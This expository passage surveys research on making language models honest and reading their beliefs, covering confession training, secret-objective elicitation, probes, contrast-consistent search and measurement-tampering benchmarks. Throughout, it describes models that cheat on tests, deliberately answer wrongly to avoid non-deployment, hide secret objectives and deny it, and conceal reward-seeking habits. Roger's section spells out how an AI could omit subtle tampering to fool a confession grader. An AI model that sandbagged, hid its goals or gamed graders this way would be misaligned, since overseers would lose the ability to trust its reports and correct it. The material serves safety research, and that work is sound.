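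A model told to expect an ideal evaluator would have to work out what such an evaluator would know. It might imagine one who sees everything, and tell the truth. Or it might imagine an unusually careful person, like the observer who checks all hundred known weaknesses of the vault's camera. That person would still miss a trick nobody has thought of. The researchers acknowledge a similar problem, that a model might discount descriptions of evaluators it finds implausible. They reply that describing feedback accurately is probably easier than making it perfect, and that the method would be useful even if it were only an improvement. They don't claim that it solves deceptive alignment.

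### An honest character learned from text

Some people think the critics have the wrong picture of training. In the vault story, the AI's behaviour seems to come almost entirely from its rewards. But a language model first learns to predict a huge amount of text, which requires being able to imitate many kinds of author, including honest ones. Further training then mostly strengthens some of these characters and weakens others. If an honest character is already much stronger than the rest, they argue, a few rewards for dishonest answers won't displace it. They point out that the workers who rate AI answers are often rushed and poorly instructed, yet the resulting models are much better than you would expect from such ratings.

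Critics reply that a model can learn the right answers despite random mistakes in its training labels, but it learns to reproduce consistent ones. Each consistent mistake, like the engineer's in the code reviews, favours the human simulator over the honest character, and correct labels don't reverse this because they reward both equally. The outcome therefore depends on the size of the honest character's initial lead and the number of consistent mistakes. The honest character may not even start ahead, because predicting text trains a model to work out what a person would say next and gives it almost no practice in reporting what its own computation has found.

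A model that simulates its supervisors has to guess what they will notice. If supervisors vary, and the model can't tell how closely a particular one will look, reporting the truth may be the easier way to get rewards. That argument applies to mistakes that only some supervisors make, but not to a bug that every engineer misses.

In the experiments with evaluator labels, Llama's even-handedness fell from 82.0% to 49.8% after training on 6,300 slanted examples, so a consistent bias in the data can undo a model's earlier good behaviour quite quickly. Qwen agreed with 47.4% of wrong sums before the researchers trained it. These are small models by 2026 standards, and a larger one might have a firmer character or learn the bias faster.

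Even a secure honest character might not lead a model to report its own beliefs, because the honest people in its training text report what people believe. An honest engineer who can't find the fault in the payment code will sincerely say that it is correct, and a model that imitates her perfectly will give the same answer, even if its own computation has found the bug. The honesty target succeeds only if the model learns from such people to say what it believes, rather than what they would believe. The result with the blog posts shows that a model's answers can go beyond what people can tell. But those answers came from a search for labels that fit together, and the researchers could confirm that they were right only because the bloggers had said who they were.

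## Training models to confess and to answer honestly

An honest character learned from text may not survive training, so developers have also tried rewarding honesty directly. Ordinary rewards tend to discourage honesty. A model that passes its programming tests by cheating earns the full reward if it keeps quiet, and would probably lose some of it by admitting this. Self-report training avoids the problem by separately rewarding the model for admitting what it did wrong.

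### How a confession earns its reward

The version that OpenAI calls confessions is the clearest example. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking in four steps:

1. The model does a task, such as writing a program, and a grader scores the answer for correctness, safety, style and other qualities.
2. A system message asks the model for a confession. The model lists everything the answer should have done, including things the user didn't spell out, says whether the answer did each of them, and notes anything it was unsure about.
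3. A separate grader scores the confession for honesty alone, by checking whether the list is complete, the verdicts are accurate and the doubts are all there.
4. Training applies each score only to the text it belongs to, so admitting a fault cannot lower the reward for the task.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare confession training to an anonymous tip line where a wrongdoer can turn himself in, collect the reward and keep the proceeds of the crime.

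The confession grader isn't told whether the model broke a rule, because developers who knew that could penalise the model directly. Instead, it judges only whether the model's account is convincing and backed by evidence. This lets developers add confessions to ordinary training on any task, but it also means that the model could try to fool the confession grader, just as it may have fooled the task grader.

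Barak and colleagues expect a model not to bother deceiving the grader of its confession, because an honest confession is usually the easier way to earn the reward. If a programming problem is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating, cheating earns more reward on average. But once the model has cheated, it can easily show how, and the grader can easily check the explanation. Even if a false confession would fool the grader half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average as long as the grader accepts honest confessions more than half the time.

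### A grader that could not count

OpenAI tested this argument by training a model against a weak grader. One user asked for a chef's letter with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to exploit this by writing a number after each sentence, labelling an eleven-word greeting "(12)". As training went on, the grader caught fewer and fewer of these miscounts. The same weak model also graded the confessions, yet they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure. In its confession about the chef's letter, it reported that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words.

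OpenAI also ran tests designed to provoke cheating, made-up facts and broken instructions. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it 4.4% of the time. This appears to be a share of all answers, so the share of faults not admitted would be higher. For example, if the model had misbehaved in a fifth of its answers, it would have failed to admit 22% of those faults. OpenAI attributes almost all of the misses to confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake.

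Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. The training changed little when the model had behaved well, but it made the model more likely to say plainly that it had failed when it had misbehaved. Before the training, the model often said it wasn't sure in those cases.

One test seemed to show the opposite. The model was told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. The trained model admitted submitting wrong answers, but often did not say it was trying to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues count these as borderline cases, but the motive is what a supervisor would most want to know.

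### From school questions to secret objectives

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) asked whether a model that learns to admit small mistakes will also admit large ones. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two conversations from each, one with a correct answer and one with a false answer. In each conversation, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations.

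Next, the researchers gave the model secret objectives. A travel assistant had to book every visitor on American Airlines even though its flights cost far more, and a tutor had to get users to give their email addresses. The system prompt told the model to keep the objective confidential. When questioned afterwards, the ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective. The trained model almost always admitted it, and rarely claimed to have one when it didn't. On a scale that combines both kinds of accuracy, where 1 is perfect, the trained model scored 0.98 and the ordinary model scored 0. Under further questioning, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. It still pursued its secret objectives as successfully as before.

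The model had just read these secrets in its instructions. Confessing also meant disobeying the system prompt, and the training had made the model less obedient in general. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's request, it followed the system instruction 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the confessions but was probably not their main cause.

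The researchers then varied the training to see why it worked. In one variation, they trained only the admissions and inserted the false answers into the conversation, so the model never learned to produce them. The model then revealed no details of its secrets on any of the four tasks. In another, they used hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. The effect mostly disappeared when they trained the model to give verdicts that matched the facts, but much of it returned when the verdicts matched the model's mistaken beliefs.

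That second result matters for attempts to train honesty by rewarding truth. Honest answers and true answers are the same when the AI's best guesses are always right, as in Friedl and colleagues' theorem. Here the model's guesses were wrong, and training on accurate labels taught it to say something other than what it believed.

### Five models that lie

Wang and colleagues wanted methods for questions that nobody can check, so they set themselves a stricter rule. They could not use any labels from the situations they would test, and could train on honest behaviour only in unrelated situations.

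They assembled five test settings. The first was the MASK benchmark. In the second, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered multiple-choice questions correctly until the user said something like he wanted to steal a neighbour's Wi-Fi password, and then it chose a wrong answer. In the third, a model did mathematics badly unless the prompt contained a password. In the fourth, a model obeyed instructions written in a simple cipher and denied having received any. In the fifth, a model had learned to please an imaginary grader with odd tastes, for example by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, and it hid the reason.

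The researchers used Claude to write about 10,000 system prompts that encourage deception as training data. One told a car-repair assistant to play down dangerous faults. The model learned to answer honestly when a user asked about its instructions or about bad advice it had given. This training raised the average rate of honest answers across the five settings from 27% to 52%, and a prompt asking for complete honesty raised it to 65%. Training on unrelated material, such as code or web text, helped much less, so the improvement did not come simply from the models forgetting how to lie.

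The cipher case is the closest to ELK. An overseer who cannot read the cipher cannot tell whether the model's denial is true, and the model had been taught to say what such an overseer would believe. Yet after honesty training and with the prompt, the model could decode a secret instruction and report it in English. The case is easy in one respect, because the hidden message was an ordinary English sentence in code.

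The chocolate-loving model was the hardest to make honest. Honesty training got it to 36% honesty, compared with 10% for prompting alone. The questions were about the model's own goals, and the researchers aren't sure how well it understands those goals.

Researchers had set up most of these models to lie. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied a more natural case, Chinese models whose developers train them to avoid or give false answers about politically sensitive topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they must have some of the relevant knowledge. On 90 questions, training the models to be honest on unrelated topics and prompting them without the usual chat format were among the methods that most reliably increased true answers. No method removed the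 false answers completely.

### Was there any lying to correct?

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the study of five settings, has compared it with the other two. He concludes that training a model to tell the truth works and carries over to new situations, but only if the training includes cases where the model would otherwise have lied. For example, rewarding a model for saying that elephants are bigger than mice does not teach it honesty if it already says so.

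The experiment with school questions fits his reading. Before any training, GPT-4.1 judged its own answers correctly 99% of the time, so there was no dishonesty for the admissions to correct. When Li and colleagues trained it only to give false answers, its accuracy in judging them fell to 72% (guessing would give 50%). Learning to answer falsely had apparently made its reports about its own answers less reliable, so the admissions then had something to correct.

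Marks doubts that OpenAI's results show the same thing. Its model already confessed well without the training, and the tests gave it no obvious reason to lie in a confession. He suspects that training made the confessions more thorough without making the model more honest. Boaz Barak, one of the OpenAI researchers, agreed that the model confessed well from the start and that the tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour rather than false confessions. His colleague Gabriel Wu reported that the untrained model's failures included no deliberate omissions either.

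Wu did not accept that the model had merely learned what its grader rewarded, because the tests used a different grader. That grader was given a question specific to each test, such as whether the confession admitted to answering problems incorrectly. But he acknowledged that something similar might be happening. The training grader tended to score long confessions higher, and these are more likely to contain a sentence that sounds like an admission. On some tests, the trained model also confessed slightly more often to things it hadn't done.

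Barak thought the miscounted sentences were better evidence, because the model had learned to cheat without being taught to and its confessions still improved. Marks replied that they might have improved even without a reward for confessing. He had not seen models hide their cheating more under questioning as they got better at cheating, and he weakly expected them to hide it less. Barak expected that accuracy would have stayed flat without the reward. Running the same training without the reward would settle this, but OpenAI had not done so at the time of the exchange. Until someone does, the experiment shows that a model's confessions can stay accurate while it learns to cheat, but not that the reward is the reason.

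### A channel reserved for honesty

OpenAI's confessions may work partly because they come in a separate format that developers reward only for honesty. Marks thinks such a channel should be possible because models already have something like it. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, and they often openly plan to cheat in that reasoning, apparently because hiding the plan would not increase their reward.

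Wang and colleagues tried to build an honest-only channel by training a model to answer honestly whenever a special marker appeared. The model still sometimes lied after the marker, and it also became more honest when the marker was absent, so the two modes were not separate. The researchers tried to separate them by training the ordinary assistant to lie, and by giving the honest mode a bizarre style full of punctuation art. Neither method did better than plain honesty training. Marks concluded that nobody had clearly made the idea work, though he still expects that somebody will. Barak was cautiously optimistic and thought OpenAI's results counted somewhat against Marks's conclusion.

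In a later experiment, *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) add a small set of extra weights to a model and leave them switched off while it answers. They then switch the weights on to produce an "honest persona", which reviews the answer with access to the original model's internal state. The original model never receives the review, so making the persona more suspicious cannot make the original model's answers worse.

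Dietz and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 that had learned to please an imaginary grader and to deny doing so. An outsider cannot easily spot this behaviour, because the grader's tastes are fictional. Half of the test answers showed it. The persona flagged 96.6% of those and correctly cleared 95.3% of the others. The same model without the extra weights admitted nothing. An ordinary Llama, not trained on the imaginary grader, flagged 46.1% of the bad answers, so nearly half could be detected without knowing the grader's tastes. The persona often named the specific taste an answer catered to, although none of those tastes appeared in its training examples.

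This is the best evidence so far that a separate honest voice can work. However, the researchers trained each version of the persona only once and reported results from the best of two to four wordings of the request for a review. Their main comparison is with models that had no honesty training, so it doesn't show whether a separate voice works better than training the whole model to be honest. That second comparison went badly for Wang and colleagues.

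Asking a model for a separate report without training it to give one seems to do little. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a model prompted to fill in a structured record along with its answer repeated the answer's content in the record.

### When nobody rewards the admission

Developers might be able to skip self-report training if a model that already admits its failures keeps doing so. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and a puzzle that requires combining four numbers to reach a target. The model habitually reported its failures at the start. The researchers then rewarded it only for solving puzzles, and repeated the training 20 times.

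The finished models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. In one test, the researchers resumed training one model ten times from the same halfway point, changing only the random choices that followed, and the results ranged from 11% to 88%. Even changing how the computer grouped its calculations, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic, could move a model from one end of the range to the other.

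Behaviours other than admissions can also be unstable. Feng and colleagues trained models that sometimes said "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether to say it, the models ended up saying it anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt determined it, 19 of the 20 models followed the rule perfectly to the end. Behaviour that training does not determine can drift, which is an argument for rewarding admissions explicitly, as confession training does. It also means that an honest result from one training run is weak evidence about the next. Feng and colleagues reduced the spread by penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed answers, though the smallest models then solved fewer puzzles.

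The reward for the task may also teach a model to make claims it cannot support. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) proposes a way to check a reward for this problem before training, and a training schedule that avoids it. The experiments used only small open models, on a synthetic task, a coding task and school mathematics.

### When silence pays

Fabien Roger, another author of the five-setting study, thinks that confessions will work for blatant cheating but fail in the cases where ELK was always expected to be hard. If an AI tampers with the evidence in a way that people would not notice, checking a confession that mentions only minor problems is as hard as checking the original work. He expects such an AI to answer as the human simulator would.

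He illustrated the incentive with numbers. Suppose a confession earns 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the grader has a 0.1% chance of noticing if the AI leaves some subtle tampering out of its confession, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding and marking the confession as inaccurate if the AI explains the tampering. An AI that admits a few small faults but not the tampering earns 0.999 on average, while an honest one earns 0.95. Training on this reward teaches the AI to stay silent about the tampering, and would do so whenever the grader is more likely to misread an explanation than to catch an omission.

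Barak answered that OpenAI is looking at ways to make the grader more powerful, for example by letting it use more computation on each case than the model does. By Roger's figures, the grader would have to catch more than 5% of omissions instead of 0.1%, or misread far fewer explanations.

OpenAI is also shaping the reward to heavily penalize leaving out any tampering or judgement call. If the AI loses P when the grader catches an omission, silence earns 0.999 − 0.001 × P, which falls below 0.95 only when P is more than 49, or about 49 times the ordinary reward. A grader that misreads explanations might also accuse an honest AI of hiding something. If that happened more than once in a thousand confessions, raising the penalty would lower the reward for honesty more than the reward for silence.

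Roger himself had suggested a bonus for the worst fault that the AI accurately admits. If the grader understands the explanation 95% of the time, a bonus of just over 5% of the ordinary reward is enough to make honesty the better-rewarded choice. If the grader understands it only 20% of the time, the bonus has to be about four times the ordinary reward. A bonus that large would encourage a model to invent faults that the grader cannot rule out. Roger thought the bonus would probably deal with most blatant cheating, but perhaps not with an AI that deliberately does poor work on a task with no clear standard.

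Barak replied more broadly that a model can rarely be sure what it will get away with, so confessing is safer. Roger pointed out that a very capable AI may be almost certain that it isn't in training, and that the disasters people most want reported, such as an AI trying to copy itself out of the company's control, may never come up in training.

Barak thinks honesty could become a reflex that no longer depends on the AI's calculations. He compares it to training a model to write an exclamation mark after every "apple", which even a very intelligent model might be unable to stop doing. A model with such a reflex could still try to trick itself by writing something earlier in the conversation that would make its later confession inaccurate. Barak says nobody yet knows how to prevent this, though he would count it as progress if models had to resort to it.

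The result with the phrase "Thanks for the question" supports part of Roger's comparison, because a simple rule with a visible cue became almost perfectly reliable. A model could probably learn to write a confession whenever someone asks for one. But when the fault is hidden, no visible cue shows it what to confess, and Roger doubts that it would learn this part.

### Planting faults

A reader of Roger's objection suggested that developers could plant subtle loopholes in tasks and reward the model for admitting that it used one. In the code-review case, the firm might leave a flaw in the test program that no engineer would notice. If the AI exploited it, the firm would know what an honest confession should say. A human simulator would lose the reward because it would answer as an engineer would, and so would not mention the flaw.

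Dietz and colleagues trained their honest persona roughly as follows. Another AI wrote pairs of system prompts, one neutral and one that nudged the model towards a particular fault, such as flattering a user about an essay. Unlike a normal reviewer, the AI that wrote the reviews used for training saw both prompts and both answers. The researchers tried to keep only examples in which the model had misbehaved and knew it, but the prompt and the answer did not reveal this. In one version they left out every topic related to pleasing graders, and the persona still reached 96% accuracy on the model that had that fault. So honesty about planted faults can carry over to faults of a different kind.

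Training a model to admit faults may make it more honest in general only if the faults are its own. In the experiment with school questions, training a model to admit false answers that the researchers had inserted did little for its honesty elsewhere. This limit may not be strict, since Dietz and colleagues got the same 96% when they trained on answers written by the ordinary Llama. But those answers came from a close relative of the model they were training.

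Roger worries that the AI might recognise the planted faults. A model that schemes against its developers could then admit every planted fault and hide the others. He thinks the method could still be good enough for AI at roughly human level, where habits such as following instructions generalise well. Barak and colleagues prefer to spread confessions across all of training, partly so that models don't learn to confess only in situations that look like safety tests.

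Planting faults is also similar to using a trusted operator in the diamond vault, and the same counterexample applies. The AI might learn to report only the tricks that people can think of planting. Planting faults may be good enough for a firm worried about ordinary bugs and loopholes, but a worst-case guarantee would also have to cover tricks that nobody could plant.

The researchers got these results without solving ELK. They trained models on faults that someone could check, and relied on honesty carrying over to other cases. It carried over to secrets in a system prompt, facts that a government dislikes, and habits that a model had been trained to deny. In each case, the model was withholding something that a person could understand if told. The methods do worse when the model seems not to know that anything is wrong, and OpenAI attributes nearly all of its missed confessions to this.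 Some of those models may really have been confused, but a human simulator's confession would look just as sincere.

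## Reading a model's beliefs from its internals

Supervisors who read only a model's confession won't notice if it leaves out a bug it detected, but they could look inside the model instead. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it covers only training that depends on the AI's behaviour. In their weather reporter example, the developers can't observe whether the sun was shining, but they might be able to read the reporter's estimate from its computation.

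A language model is in some ways easier to examine than a person, although it is hard to know what the numbers inside it mean. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that researchers can see every number, change any of them, watch how the output changes, and start again with a model that has no memory of the earlier tests.

### Activations and probes

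A language model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called activations. It passes these lists through a series of layers, and each layer adjusts the list for every word using the lists for earlier words. The model predicts the next word from the last word's list in the final layer, so anything that affects the prediction has to do so through that list.

A probe is a separate, much smaller model that uses some of the activations to answer a fixed question, such as whether a sentence is true, without access to the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each activation by a weight and turn the sum into a score. To train one, researchers run many statements through the larger model, record the activations, and adjust the weights until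 true statements score high and false ones score low.

In ELK terms, a probe is a very limited reporter. Because it is only a weighted sum, it can't simulate an engineer reading a program. It can give her verdict only if the model has already computed what she would say and stored it in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The risk of getting a human simulator therefore depends on what the model stores and which stored answer the probe learns to extract.

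### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid the supervisors' mistakes by using no labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a yes-or-no question can't have both answers. They write out each question twice, once with "yes" as the answer and once with "no", and record the model's activations for both. Then they look for a probe whose two scores, p(yes) and p(no), make this quantity as small as possible on average:

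(p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + (min(p(yes), p(no)))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second is small when the probe is confident, and without it the probe could bring the total to 0 by assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and the contradictory pair 0.9 and 0.8 gives 1.13.

Across ten sets of questions and five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the right answers gave 83.7%. The method doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so the researchers scored it both ways and kept the better result. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy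 fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. Its probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe seemed to be detecting something that the misleading prompt had not changed.

But many things besides truth come in consistent pairs. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that any property dividing the questions into two groups can satisfy the formula perfectly. For example, a probe could give 1 and 0 to questions that end with the word "banana", and 0 and 1 to the rest. It would always be consistent and confident, so its total would be zero.

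Like Friedl and colleagues' theorem, this shows only what a method may find, so experiments are needed to see what it does find. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film-review prompts. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

In a more realistic experiment, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert and gave her a random opinion of each review. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment. In another, the prompt showed Alice answering questions correctly except those about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the probes then gave her wrong answer about companies, although they differed from the others only in their random starting weights. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probes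 in the film experiment may not have been tracking anyone's beliefs, and could simply have been detecting whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice.

There were other reasons for doubt. Scott Emmons had noticed that a standard statistical method without a consistency rule did 97–98% as well on the original data. Burns and colleagues also subtract averages before the search to remove the most obvious difference within each pair, that one version ends in "yes" and the other in "no". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge either.

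Adding more rules of logic may not help much. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, since that helps predict what they write. Those beliefs, like an engineer's, are roughly consistent, so a test for consistency can't show whose beliefs it has found. The same worry applies to unsupervised labelling methods that look for answers that fit together.

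### Alice, Bob and the right answer

Testing whether a probe can ignore what a model says requires a model that gives wrong answers in a known way. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". For example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he agrees that 21 + 34 is 65. He says a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. They trained eight language models on 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models.

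The researchers trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. On Alice's questions, the right answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could have learned to detect either one.

A probe's score is how often it rated a true example above a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. The best kind of probe scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, compared with 0.53 for probes trained to follow Bob's answers. Probes trained on the right answers for Alice scored 0.87 on her hard questions, so the best probes recovered about three quarters of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87. The best probes were mostly tracking the truth rather than the answer the model was about to give, even on questions harder than any they had trained on.

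Probes on the middle layers tended to follow the truth, while some on later layers matched what the model was going to say. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer. They could choose it using questions like the training ones, without knowing any of Bob's right answers.

Contrast-consistent search rarely copied the model's output, but it was less accurate. It recovered 54% of the difference when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, the use its inventors intended. On one model, varying the prompt style cut the share it recovered from 67% to about zero, while the best probe trained on labels fell only from 87% to 83%.

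Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of anomaly detection, the approach that the Alignment Research Center had proposed. They recorded the outputs of probes on every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case was from that pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of about 0.95. An engineer can use a detector like this to learn when not to trust a verdict, but not to find the right one.

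These results come from models that had learned the right answers before they were trained to give Bob's. In most experiments, the researchers changed only a small set of added weights. When they retrained all the weights, the best probes recovered 69% of the difference instead of 76%. A model whose training had rewarded the supervisor's answers for much longer might represent the truth less distinctly.

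### Truth or the supervisor's opinion

Some people hope that a model stores what is true separately from what its supervisor would say, so that a well-chosen probe could read only the truth. The experiments support the idea of separate storage. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe directly on the right answers to Bob's questions, it scored 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's, so the model still represented the true answers almost as well when it gave false ones. In the film experiment, the activations formed groups by Alice's opinion and, within those, by the review's real sentiment. The model represented both, but Alice's opinion was more prominent.

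A probe that tracks the truth and one that tracks the supervisor's opinion fit correct labels equally well. If the labels also contain the supervisor's predictable mistakes, the second probe fits better. Using a probe therefore moves the problem of choosing between these two reporters from the model's training to the probe's, without solving it.

Mallen and colleagues' test separates the truth from what the model says, but not from what the supervisor believes. Bob follows a crude rule, unlike a person who simply has less evidence than the model, and nothing in the training rewards a probe for reading his opinion. A closer test would use questions that a human examiner gets right when they are easy and predictably wrong when they are hard. The experiment by Canavan and colleagues is nearer to this, and its results are less encouraging. A professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods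 by more than ten points.

Labels help if they include cases where the opinion is wrong. In all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a probe trained on the right answers worked well. Alice's random opinions were wrong about half the time, so a probe that read them would have done poorly. A firm could do something similar by having senior engineers label programs that a junior engineer misjudged. Those labels would count against a probe that read the junior engineer's opinion, but not against one that read the senior engineers' opinion. The trusted operator in the diamond vault failed for the same reason.

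Friedl and colleagues' theorem would not strictly apply to training that uses feedback from a probe. But if developers reward a model for agreeing with its probe, training can raise the reward either by making the model's answers match its beliefs or by changing its activations until the probe's output matches whatever the model says. Using the probe only to check a finished model avoids rewarding such changes to the activations.

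### Tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the diamond vault into a test. The vault is a list in a short computer program. A robber and a protector each run a few commands, and then three lines of code check the contents for something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as one, and the word "Diamond". All three checks may pass even after the robber removes the diamond, because a hard rock remains and other commands force the other two checks to pass. The aim is to tell such cases from those in which the checks pass because the diamond is there.

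The researchers trained a model to predict the checks. On simple programs, where nobody could tamper successfully, the checks served as reliable labels. On complicated programs, the researchers gave the methods the results of the checks but not the correct labels. They also built three similar tests. One used stories about an AI that has to earn a profit and may forge its bank records, another used passages of text that a model had altered, and the last used ordinary code, which can pass its tests and still be wrong. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first one will pass tests of 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

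One method looks for traces of failed tampering. If two checks pass and one fails, somebody has probably interfered, so the researchers trained a probe to recognise such cases and then applied it where all the checks had passed. This directly tests whether hidden tampering resembles visible tampering. The method did best on the stories, though it was still far from perfect, and it beat the simple baselines on the altered texts. On the diamond programs, four methods beat the baselines, but the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true answers.

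A probe trained only on the simple cases did worse than guessing on the stories, because it tended to score the forged profits above the real ones. This is a worse result for anyone hoping that honesty will carry over from easy questions than if the probe had performed at chance.

No method closed much of the gap on the code task, which is the closest to what a real reviewer does. The models weren't good at this task, so the result may show only that a probe can't find what a model hasn't worked out. The test also lacked failed tampering attempts that left strong evidence behind, which the most successful method relied on.

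### Secrets that models keep

Later studies gave models something specific to hide. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model. One gives hints about a secret word that it must never say. Another obeys instructions written in a simple code but won't reveal them. The last behaves as if it knows whether the user is a man or a woman but denies knowing. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret, with or without various tools.

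Some of the tools read the activations. The logit lens shows which words the model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer, and the sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into many separate features that people can try to describe. Both helped the guesser when the secret could affect the conversation. The same readings from a model without the secret didn't help, except with the coded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode.

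The most effective methods did not use the model's internals. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This exposed the coded instructions and the user's sex more than 90% of the time. Reading the activations worked less well, partly because a model can refuse a direct question without recalling the secret, so the activations may not contain it. A probe on the code reviewer could fail for the same reason if the reviewer approves the payment code without checking it for bugs.

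The experiment also shows how easily a test can make the tools look better than they are. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the three kinds of model on little besides their secret, which left strong traces in the activations and made the secret unrealistically easy for the internal methods to find. After they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, nearly every method failed to get the secret word from a model that refused to discuss it.

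### Asking a second model to read the activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, use a language model as the reader. They start from a copy of the model they want to study, insert activations from the original into the copy, and ask the copy about them in ordinary English. To insert an activation v at a place where the copy's own activation is h, they compute

h + |h| × v / |v|

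which adds v after scaling it to the same size as h. They trained the copy, which they call an oracle, on about a million examples. Some asked it about another conversation's instructions, others asked it to guess the words before or after the activations, and others were yes-or-no questions, including whether a statement was true.

None of the oracle's training examples came from a model with a secret, but it still did better than the earlier internal methods on the secrets that Cywiński and colleagues had planted. It scored 59% against 52% on the coded instructions, and 21% against 4% on the secret word. On two of the three secrets, it matched or beat the best methods that use only conversation. When the researchers gave it the difference between a model's activations before and after further training, it could often identify the subject of that training, such as risky financial advice,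 from prompts unrelated to money.

An oracle can give much more detailed answers than a linear probe, but it is harder to know where those answers come from. A probe can only read a verdict that the model has stored. An oracle is a capable language model, so if it is asked whether the payment code is correct, it could find the model's verdict in the activations, or it could work out what the code was and give the conclusion an engineer would reach. Its training on true and false statements doesn't favour the first method, because people labelled those statements. The experiments with secrets don't test which method it uses either, because researchers had planted the right answer in each case. One oracle also got the secret word only 21% of the time, and a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one.

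Dietz and colleagues argue that the system reading a model's beliefs should be part of the model itself, as their honest persona is. They cite findings that models explain their own computations better than other models do. These findings make it likely that an internal reader has better access to those computations, but they don't show whether the persona reports what the model knows or what a reviewer would say about it.

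### When a representation counts as a belief

Suppose a probe on the code reviewer gives a high score to "this code is faulty" while the reviewer calls the code correct. Before accusing it of dishonesty, the firm has to decide whether the score reflects a belief. Some critics say that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected people for having offspring, but people track the truth at least some of the time because it helps them reproduce.

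People's beliefs show up in their bets, but a model has no use for money, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal mark that the model gives to sentences it takes to be true and uses in deciding what to output. They propose four standards for it:

- **Accuracy:** it should match the facts where the model can be expected to know them.
- **Coherence:** it should respect logic, so that a claim and its denial get probabilities that add up to 1.
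- **Uniformity:** it should mark truth in the same way across subjects, from geography to payment code.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it when it produces its output.

A representation can meet each of these to different degrees, and the more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. If nothing in a model comes close, Herrmann and Levinstein think there would be little point in saying that the model believes anything, and then it would have nothing to be honest about.

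Contrast-consistent search selects for coherence in the hope that accuracy will follow, which is why Alice's opinions could mislead it. Mallen and colleagues' probes do well on accuracy, but the researchers built a separate model for each set of questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about uniformity. Uniformity is the most important standard for questions we can't check, because a probe that detects truth about capital cities and sums is only useful for payment code if the model represents truth the same way there.

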